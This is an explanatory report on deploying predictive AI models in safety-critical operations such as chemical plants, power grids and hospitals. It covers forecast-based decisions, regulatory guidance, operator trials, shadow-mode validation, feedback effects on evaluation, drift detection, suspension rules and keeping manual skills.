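| 14:00 | The model gives a 40% chance of passing 95°C by 15:00, most likely at about 14:45. The thermometer shows a steady 80°C | A shutdown takes 15 minutes to work. With 5 minutes' allowance, the latest start is 14:25 |
| 14:02 | A second thermometer with separate wiring shows 80.3°C | The reading is right |
| 14:04 | The model's inputs are up to date and its nowcast is 80.5°C. The cooling valve is 89% open instead of the usual 55%, and is opening by one point a minute | Model and sensor agree about the present |
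| 14:07 | Feed rate and water temperature are within the tested range, but the test data include only three cooling failures | The 40% is a rough figure; the true risk might be 10% or 70% |
| 14:10 | The operator cuts the feed by 20% and sends a colleague to the strainer | Less feed means less heat. The next check is at 14:20 |
| 14:18 | The colleague reads a pressure drop of 1.2 bar across the strainer, compared with 0.3 when it is clean | The strainer is clogging |
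| 14:20 | The operator decides to switch to the standby strainer and not to shut down | The switch takes 10 minutes |
| 14:30 | The standby strainer is in service and the valve has closed to 44% | Cooling has recovered |
| 14:50 | Valve and temperature have been steady for 20 minutes | The operator restores the feed |

The thermometer was calm because the controller was compensating for the blockage. That could continue only until the valve was fully open, at about 14:15. Even then the reactor would have warmed slowly at first, by less than 2°C by 14:25, the last moment for a safe shutdown. An operator who waited for the thermometer to confirm the forecast would have waited too long. (An ordinary alarm on the valve's position would have caught the problem too, so this plant may not need the model.)

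The formula gives different results for the two actions. Suppose passing the limit would cost $400,000. Cutting the feed costs $1,500 and would avoid an average of $320,000 of that loss if done at 14:10, but only $240,000 if done at 14:25. The cut is worth making at once if the risk is above about 2%, so the operator doesn't need to know whether the risk is 10% or 70%. A shutdown costs $60,000 and would avoid the whole loss at either time, so the operator has no reason to order it before 14:25.

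The feed cut also moved the deadline for starting a shutdown to 14:55. With less heat to remove, the valve would not be fully open until about 14:40, and the temperature was now forecast to reach 95°C at about 15:15. If the colleague had found a normal pressure drop at 14:18, the operator would have had another half hour to check whether the valve's position signal was faulty.

### Should a forecast be allowed to relax a limit?

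In the example, the operator cut the feed based on a forecast alone but restored it only after 20 minutes of good readings. A plant could make this a general rule by letting operators act more cautiously on a forecast but requiring a measurement before they relax a limit.

The main argument for the rule is that the two kinds of error then have very different consequences. In the example of 1,000 shifts, the model gave 49 false warnings and missed four events. If forecasts can only tighten limits, the false warnings reduce output somewhat, and the four missed events occur with the plant's normal safety margin. If a calm forecast can also loosen limits, those four events occur with a smaller margin.

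The rule also protects against managers who, under pressure to produce, may look for a forecast that lets them carry on. If they can consult five independent models, each with a 5% chance of being wrongly reassuring, there is a 23% chance that at least one will be. The rule also requires no calculation, which makes it easier for an operator to apply at three in the morning.

Many systems have no cautious direction, because guarding against one danger can increase another. Releasing water early protects a dam but may flood people downstream. Treating a predicted drop in blood pressure can push it too high, as some of the surgical patients' records suggest. Designers of such systems need to set a limit for each danger. A forecast can then justify moving away from one limit only while measurements show enough room before the other.

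Measurements can also be wrong. The level gauge at Texas City showed a low and falling level, so the rule, read literally, would have allowed operators to keep filling the tower. The rule should therefore require confirmation from a second, independent measurement.

Power grid operators can't follow the rule literally. An operator who has limited the flow on a line in case a neighbouring line fails can't measure what would happen after that failure. The only evidence that the limit is no longer needed is a new contingency analysis. Many limits are also calculated themselves. A line's rating, for instance, depends on assumptions about how fast the air cools it.

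Japan's nuclear regulator is stricter than the rule. In areas farther from a damaged plant, it requires that even precautions such as evacuation be based on measured radiation.

### Systems that relax limits on a forecast

Several safety-critical systems relax limits based on a forecast or a risk model. At Lake Mendocino, operators may keep extra water in the flood space when no storm is forecast. An American aircraft flying on instruments normally must carry enough fuel to reach its destination, continue to an alternate airport and then fly for another 45 minutes. The pilot can leave out the alternate if the forecast for the destination, from an hour before arrival to an hour after, shows clouds no lower than 2,000 feet and visibility of at least three miles.

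FERC ordered grid companies in 2021 to base short-term line ratings on forecast air temperature, because a line can carry more power on a cool day. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets some plants keep safety equipment out of service longer than the standard time if a risk model shows the added danger is small.

These arrangements share features that make them much safer than an operator deciding to trust a good forecast. Most have a limit that no forecast can change. The lake's operators can keep at most 11,650 acre-feet of extra water, the aircraft always carries its 45-minute reserve, and the nuclear extension ends after 30 days whatever the model calculates. People must also repeat the calculation when conditions change. Grid companies update their ratings at least hourly, and nuclear staff recalculate the risk when other equipment goes out of service.

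There also has to be time to undo the relaxation after the forecast changes:

$$\text{safe relaxation} \le \text{rate of return} \times \text{warning time}$$

At Lake Mendocino, releasing all the extra water in five days requires about 2,330 acre-feet a day. If forecasters recognised a storm only two days ahead, operators could release 4,660 acre-feet at that rate, and nearly 7,000 would still be in the flood space when the storm arrived.

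Operators on shift may tighten limits in response to a forecast, but they may relax them only on confirmed measurements or under a written rule that sets a fixed maximum, a time for rechecking and a way to return to the ordinary limit. Regulators or engineers approve such rules in advance, when they have time to test them against bad forecasts. If the forecast fails to arrive, the ordinary limit should apply.

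### Official guidance

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies supports several of the six steps. It advises plants to train staff to check AI output against alternative sensors, such as human senses or vibration, temperature and voltage readings, and to know what to do if the output is invalid. It also advises plants to learn in which states a model can fail and how its false alarm rate compares with the base rate of real events.

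The agencies also recommend setting thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, but leave each plant to choose the values. A plant might go back to its ordinary alarms if the nowcast fails the innovation test for ten minutes or an important input is missing. The screen then has to show clearly that the model is off, or operators may take the absence of warnings to mean that nothing is wrong.

CISA and its partners are firmer about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". When a language model writes up the forecast, as in Ben Yosef's plant study, operators should therefore take the numbers from the forecasting model's own display. The guidance is voluntary, and it doesn't cover what to do if the alternative sensor and the model still disagree after the check.

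NERC's mandatory standards for North American grids require a transmission operator to start its prepared plan when monitoring or a real-time assessment finds a limit exceeded. The assessment covers potential conditions as well as existing ones, so a simulated overload can require the operator to act even when every meter reading is normal.

The European Union has a law on human oversight of AI, but it doesn't apply yet and may not cover many advisory models. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions.

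According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the law's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. Only one, on quality management, had come out by then.

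On 19 May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk (Agence Europe, *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). The examples in the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* place a model that only warns a grid control centre of coming outages outside the high-risk category, because the model is one precaution among several, the operator takes any action, and a false warning doesn't itself cause an outage.

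That reasoning covers false warnings but not missed ones, which are a danger once operators rely on the model to warn them. The boundary is also hard to apply. In the same examples, a system is high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdowns. A tool that forecasts overloads and helps the operator choose what to disconnect could fit either description. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

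Even where Article 14 applies, operators who are aware of automation bias may still show it, as the trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggests. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether the oversight works. Finding out whether operators press an override button when they should requires an experiment, because a checklist can only confirm that the button exists.

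### Support tools in a simulated control room

Researchers in Italy and Ireland have run a series of experiments on a simulated formaldehyde plant. In each scenario a piece of equipment failed, such as a pressure controller or a nitrogen valve, and the participant had to keep the plant safe. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe how 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, behaved with four displays. One group had an AI system that recommended actions alongside the usual written procedures on screen.

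Many in that group preferred the written procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they were short of time. Participants stopped using the AI when it seemed to conflict with the procedures, and several didn't notice its suggestions right away. These observations come without figures for how often each occurred, but they suggest that a plant should write the forecast into its procedures instead of displaying it as a competing source of instructions.

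The display design also affected how participants performed. The group whose alarms were not ranked by importance reacted more slowly than the others and opened more screens than necessary. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, but none of them managed to ignore the other alarms. An operator in that situation is unlikely to work through six steps from memory, so the steps need to be on the screen or on a card.

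*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without the AI system, using data from 47 participants. Those with it performed better and had a lower workload. The paper cites similar gains from a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues with 32 graduate students, in which a tool for identifying the right procedure in a nuclear plant reduced both errors and decision time by 25%. The results on situational awareness (how well people understand what the plant is doing) are less clear. The paper reports an increase in the scenarios tested, but warns that the system could reduce awareness and lead to over-reliance.

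Physical measurements give only modest support for the lower workload. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) studied 41 people and found that those with AI support had 5–9% smaller pupils during critical alarms, a sign of less mental effort. Pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance showed no significant difference. The pupil result may be less certain than its p-value of 0.003 suggests, because the analysis used about 90 recordings from the 41 people, and recordings from the same person tend to be alike.

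The equipment failures in these scenarios were real, so the experiments show how a support tool helps during a failure, but not how operators handle a false warning or choose between a forecast and a gauge.

### Stated uncertainty, explanations and training

An experiment with pilots comes closer to that choice. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft and recommended a response. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw its confidence at each moment. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

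Unlike an overall reliability figure, a current confidence figure can help an operator decide which particular warning to doubt, provided that it is calibrated and falls when conditions leave the tested range. *STAMM for Operators*, the documentation for a tool from the French agricultural research institute INRAE, describes a simple way to display confidence, with each soft sensor's value shown alongside a status of OK, warning or attention required. If the status drops, the operator can keep using the value, fall back on a measurement or ask for help. The documentation includes no trial of this design.

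The evidence for explanations is weaker. In the X-ray experiment, explanations barely helped clinicians spot a biased model's errors, and CISA and its partners say it is an open question whether explanation tools are good enough for industrial plants. A simpler explanation that identifies the main input behind a warning may still be useful. If the warning in the reactor example had listed the valve position as its main cause, the operator would have known at once which input to check.

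Training seems to work better when operators see the aid fail than when they are only given a general warning. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, tested 24 people who managed a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid make mistakes during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The study was small and brief, and people may become less careful after months of correct advice.

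Plants could include wrong forecasts in their regular simulator drills and record whether operators check an independent sensor before the deadline. In about half of the drills, the forecast should be right and the gauge faulty, because trainees who only see the model fail will learn to ignore it.

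## Testing before use and checking in service

An operator can follow the six steps only if someone has measured the model's sensitivity, its false warning rate and its tested range. Builders usually measure these in stages, starting where a wrong forecast can't hurt anyone.

| Stage | Can reveal | Can't reveal | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past incidents | Whether the model would have warned, and how early | How operators would respond; whether live data arrive on time | Better results than the baseline on incidents that played no part in building the model |
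| Simulator trials with operators | Whether operators understand a warning and act before the deadline | How often real warnings are right | Operators act in time on correct forecasts and catch most planted errors |
| Shadow mode | False warnings on site; gaps and delays in live data | Whether warnings improve decisions | Alarm load within limits, sound calibration, and enough events to support the claimed sensitivity |
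| Limited use | Effects on decisions and workload | Rare failures; slow effects such as lost skill | Better results than in similar units without the model, and no new harm |
| Full use | Drift, rare failures and loss of skill | What would have happened without the warnings | Regular reviews, for as long as the model runs |

Replaying recorded data through the model takes little effort, but a plant has few past incidents and its engineers remember all of them. They may choose inputs that would have helped the model predict those particular incidents, even if they never train it on data from them. It helps if someone outside the team picks the test incidents and adds long quiet periods to show how often the model would have given false warnings.

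Simulator trials should include frozen inputs, a wrong forecast and a sudden loss of the model. CISA and its partner agencies advise testing first on equipment built for that purpose, then on realistic non-production systems that include real hardware.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the model runs on live data but operators don't see its output. Hospitals call this a silent trial. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) lists what to check at this stage, including missing data, delays, calibration and how often a patient is of a kind the model can't handle. Because nobody acts on the warnings, engineers can also count the false ones directly.

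A predictive model needs a separate trial at each site. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own records. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system needed an alert threshold of 14 on a 100-point scale and another needed 37. Positive predictive value at those thresholds ranged from 13% to 26%. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected, or get many more false alerts.

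The four health systems could not test both versions silently, because staff already depended on the alerts. A plant should therefore run its shadow trial before anyone relies on the model. It can run later versions silently beside the current one, but the current model's warnings will still affect what happens.

Developers can also use shadow-mode records to test alert rules. Wong and colleagues recommend muting repeat alerts to reduce the load on staff. But when *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* simulated muting in another health system, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. Early false alerts had probably silenced later alerts that came closer to the onset of sepsis. That health system used the model without local tuning, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

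There is no agreed standard for silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines in health care, though the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* describes a project to write some.

### How many events a test needs

Suppose a vendor claims a sensitivity above 95%. If the true sensitivity were only 95%, the chance of catching all of *n* independent events would be 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>. To support the claim with 95% confidence, that chance has to be 5% or less:

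$$0.95^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4$$

The test therefore needs 59 events with none missed. If the model misses any, it needs more:

| Sensitivity to confirm | Events needed, none missed | One missed | Two missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Even a good model can easily fail such a test. A model with a true sensitivity of 97% has only a 17% chance of catching all 59 events. The events must also be independent, so five overloads during one storm count as closer to one event than five.

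Hospitals can fairly quickly collect enough events to test a model. Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, tested a model on 2,625 patients admitted to an English hospital over three months, of whom about 86 deteriorated. The model's red alerts were right 60% of the time, compared with 16% for the standard score. Even with 86 events, a measured sensitivity near 50% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

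The plant in the earlier example runs three shifts a day and has an event in 2% of them, so it would need almost three years of shadow mode to record 59 events. For a failure that happens once in five years, it would need 295 years. Pooling records from 20 similar plants would cut that to about 15 years, but only if the model works equally well at all of them, which the sepsis results make doubtful.

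No realistic trial can confirm that a model has high sensitivity to rare failures. Engineers can still use shadow mode to measure false warnings and the accuracy of the nowcast, and they can test the model on simulated failures and on milder events, such as a pressure passing 90% of its limit. If those results are good, the plant can add the model to its existing alarms, but a model that seems to catch every failure does not justify removing an alarm or reducing a safety margin.

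### Limited use

A plant can start by using the model on one unit and letting operators take only inexpensive, reversible actions based on its forecasts. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* that running a model silently can't show whether its warnings improve outcomes, which requires a comparison, preferably a randomised one. A company with ten similar units could introduce the model in random order and compare the units that have it with those still waiting.

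Comparing fast and slow responses to alerts doesn't show what the alerts themselves achieved. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* discusses a sepsis system whose reported result was 18.7% fewer deaths when staff confirmed an alert within three hours than when they took longer. But staff may respond faster to patients who are obviously ill, or on shifts with more nurses, and both affect survival.

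Trials can take years, and by then the model may need an update and another test (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*).

### When a successful warning looks false

Once operators act on warnings, evaluators can no longer tell from the records which warnings were correct. Suppose that in the earlier example of 1,000 shifts, operators respond to every warning and prevent 12 of the 16 events that would have followed a warning. The records will then contain only 4 events after warnings, and the other 12 correct warnings will look like false alarms.

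| | Nobody acts | Operators act |
|---|---|---|
| Events after a warning | 16 of 65 | 4 of 65 |
| Events without a warning | 4 of 935 | 4 of 935 |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 25% | 6% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 50% |

The model now looks much worse even though it hasn't changed. If operators prevented all 16 events, the last two figures would be zero. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports the same effect in simulations. When warnings raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, apparent sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and positive predictive value by about 65%.

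Retraining on these records is dangerous. In the new data, an event follows the danger signs only 6% of the time. If the warning threshold is 10%, the retrained model would not issue a warning when those signs appear, operators would stop acting, and events like the 12 they prevented would occur. The next retraining would restore the warnings, so the plant could alternate between safe and dangerous versions of the model.

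Scotland's health service faced this problem with SPARRA, a score that estimates each resident's risk of emergency admission to hospital. Family doctors could see version 3 scores while the data for version 4 accumulated. If they had given extra care to patients with a certain risk factor, that factor could look harmless in the new data. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* proposes showing doctors the higher of the two scores. This keeps version 3's warnings, including its false alarms, and slightly reduces accuracy.

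Acting on a forecast can also make it come true. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for a transplant patient with lung failure. Doctors therefore withhold an artificial lung, the patient dies, and the retrained model predicts 0%. Something similar can happen in a plant if precautionary shutdowns are counted as events, because a warning that prompts a shutdown then counts as correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can stay accurate in service while doing harm, and that a fall in its ability to rank risks may be a sign that it is doing good.

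### Ways to recover the truth

The simplest remedy is to record every action and when it happened. Engineers can then leave out the cases in which someone acted and judge the model on the rest. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) sets out conditions under which this works, roughly that the cases in which no one acted must be no safer or riskier than those with the same inputs in which someone did. That fails if operators ignore warnings because they know something that isn't in the model's inputs, such as that a technician is already working on the pump. Adding the recorded action as another input may not help, because operators act mostly when risk is high and the model may treat the action as a sign of danger.

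Engineers can also judge a warning by a sign of stress that appears before failure. In the reactor example, the temperature never reached its limit, but the clogged strainer showed that the warning was right. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes a system that predicts failures among more than 10,000 computer chips. Its operators can move work off a suspect chip to avoid damage, then run diagnostics and stress tests on the chip to check the forecast. The plant has to define the sign in advance, because otherwise an inspector who knows about the warning may find something to justify it. Some signs also never lead to a failure.

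Causal models estimate what would have happened without the action. If *A* is the share of shifts with a warning and *E* is the reduction in the overall event rate that the model's warnings achieved, Ansari and colleagues' correction amounts to

$$\text{true positive predictive value} = \text{observed value} + \frac{E}{A}$$

In the example, *E* is 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%, and *A* is 6.5%. The correction adds 18.5 percentage points to the observed 6.2% and recovers the original 25%. *E* is difficult to find because it requires a sound estimate of how well the action works. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test whether such an estimate has left out a hidden cause. Their method also covers only one prediction per patient, so it doesn't yet suit a model that updates every minute.

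The cleanest remedy is to withhold some warnings at random. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) propose keeping a random group of people without the score and training the next version on that group. They argue that this can be more ethical than the alternatives, because a holdout affects only a few people while a badly updated score harms everyone. They show that total losses can grow as the two-thirds power of the population, so a population eight times larger would have four times the losses.

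That favours health services over single plants. If the example plant withheld a tenth of its warnings, it would need about 14 years to collect 100 withheld warnings. Withholding is also hard to defend when a missed warning could kill someone. It is more acceptable for low-grade warnings that only prompt an inspection, as long as the ordinary alarms stay on.

Most plants will probably do best to record actions, check intermediate signs, and use a simulator to estimate what would have happened without the action. They can also rely on the rate of events without a warning, which needs little correction. In the example, this rate stays at 4 in 935 because operators can't act on a warning they never received. It could still change if operators become less watchful when the model gives no warning.

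### Detecting drift

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every model has a usually unstated expiry date, because populations, practices and measurements change. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues cite a sepsis score that increasingly overestimated risk during the COVID-19 pandemic. But such drift can be slow. The SPARRA researchers trained a model on data up to May 2014 and found no significant loss of accuracy in forecasts made up to May 2017.

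The nowcast gives the earliest evidence, since engineers can check it against sensors at once. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small errors that all go the same way. If *z*<sub>t</sub> is the innovation (the reading minus the nowcast) divided by its expected standard error,

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5)$$

and an alarm sounds when *S* passes 5. If the innovations are independent and follow a bell curve, a lasting bias of one standard error sets it off after about ten readings, while a sound model gives a false alarm about once in 930. A second sum with the sign of *z* reversed catches errors in the other direction. A plant that takes a reading every minute would need a higher limit, or it would get a false alarm most days.

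Checking the forecasts takes longer. In the example, engineers expect about four events without a warning in 1,000 shifts. If ten occur, chance alone is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce ten or more less than 1% of the time.

Engineers can also compare the model's inputs with its training data. They can do this before they know whether the forecasts were right, but many changes in inputs don't make forecasts less accurate. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) measures how much several models disagree on new data. Models that fit the old data equally well may disagree when conditions change in a way that reduces accuracy. In tests that included hospital data, the method gave few false alarms for harmless changes.

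*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) studies a monitoring system that chooses between retraining a model and resetting its threshold. As a rule of thumb, if the model still ranks risks well but its probabilities are inaccurate, recalibration or a new threshold may be enough. If the ranking has worsened, the model needs retraining.

### Faults that recalibration can hide

Before making either correction, engineers should check the sensors. Suppose a model forecasts a reactor's pressure from its temperature, and the thermometer drifts until it reads 3 degrees low. The pressure forecasts come out too low, so automatic recalibration raises them. They are accurate again, and nobody looks for the cause. But the high-temperature alarm uses the same thermometer, so it sounds only when the reactor is 3 degrees over the alarm setting. When a technician fixes the thermometer, the pressure forecasts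 become too high.

To avoid this, a plant can record the total correction since the last sensor check and set a maximum. Past that maximum, the software should stop adjusting and issue an inspection request.

Every new version also needs testing, even if its overall score is better. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) examined the effect of adding laboratory results to a model's inputs. When alerts were limited to the 20% of patients with the highest scores, the model caught more of the admitted patients who had laboratory results. Among those without results, the share it caught fell by 72–80% in every racial group, compared with a version retrained without the new inputs. Keeping the original scores for patients without results didn't solve the problem, because other patients moved ahead of them on the list. A plant that adds vibration sensors to half its pumps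 could neglect the other half in the same way.

The chip-monitoring system retrains on the latest 100 days of data, but a new version goes into service only if enough of its warnings are right on the 20 days set aside for validation. A plant should also require the new version to catch the past incidents that the old one caught.

### Logs and suspension

To investigate a bad forecast, engineers need the exact inputs as they arrived, with timestamps, along with the model version, the nowcast, the forecast and what the screen displayed. They also need to know who saw each warning, how they responded and what later inspections found. Operators can supply context, as in the soft-sensor tool STAMM, where they can mark a feed change or a manual sample on the timeline for the next shift and the modelling team.

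A plant should write its suspension rules before the model goes live. They might look like this:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| An important input is missing, or the nowcast fails the innovation test for ten minutes | The software suspends the model automatically |
| The operator or shift supervisor has a specific reason to distrust the forecast | Either can suspend the model at once, without permission |
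| The CUSUM passes its limit, or unwarned events clearly exceed the expected number | The responsible engineer suspends the model and looks for the cause |
| The model misses one event | The engineer investigates, and suspends it if the cause could affect other forecasts |
| The plant, a key sensor or the software changes | The model returns to shadow mode until it passes new tests |

A single miss isn't enough for automatic suspension, because a model with 80% sensitivity is expected to miss one event in five. Restoring a model should require more than suspending it, such as a written finding and the agreement of both the engineer and the operations manager. A suspended model can keep running in shadow mode so that engineers can see whether the fault persists.

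These rules are based on engineering judgement. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of deployed medical models, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, change or retire them.

### Practising without the model

When a model is suspended, operators must work without it, perhaps after years of using it. CISA and its partners warn that staff may lose the manual skills they need when AI fails. Stewart and colleagues add that growing dependence on AI could leave people unable to understand the grid it runs on. Neither source measures this loss, but the Polish colonoscopy study described earlier suggests that skills can decline within months.

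The shadow-mode period is the last good opportunity to measure how well operators do without the model. A plant can run simulator drills during this period and repeat similar ones each year with the model switched off. It should combine results from several crews, because a single crew completes too few drills to give a clear result. For example, if a crew handled 18 of 20 drills correctly before it started using the model and 13 of 20 afterwards, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight even if its skill had not changed.

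Some drills should start with the model working and remove it halfway through an incident, since that is probably harder than starting without it. New operators can learn to run the plant from its instruments before they see any forecasts. On ordinary shifts, the screen can occasionally prompt operators to enter their own forecast before it shows the model's. This takes a minute, keeps them reading the gauges, and shows whether the model still adds anything to their judgement.

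Operators can also practise on the live plant with the forecast hidden during quiet periods, while a supervisor watches the forecast and steps in if a serious warning appears. Choosing these periods at random also provides some of the untreated cases engineers need for retraining.
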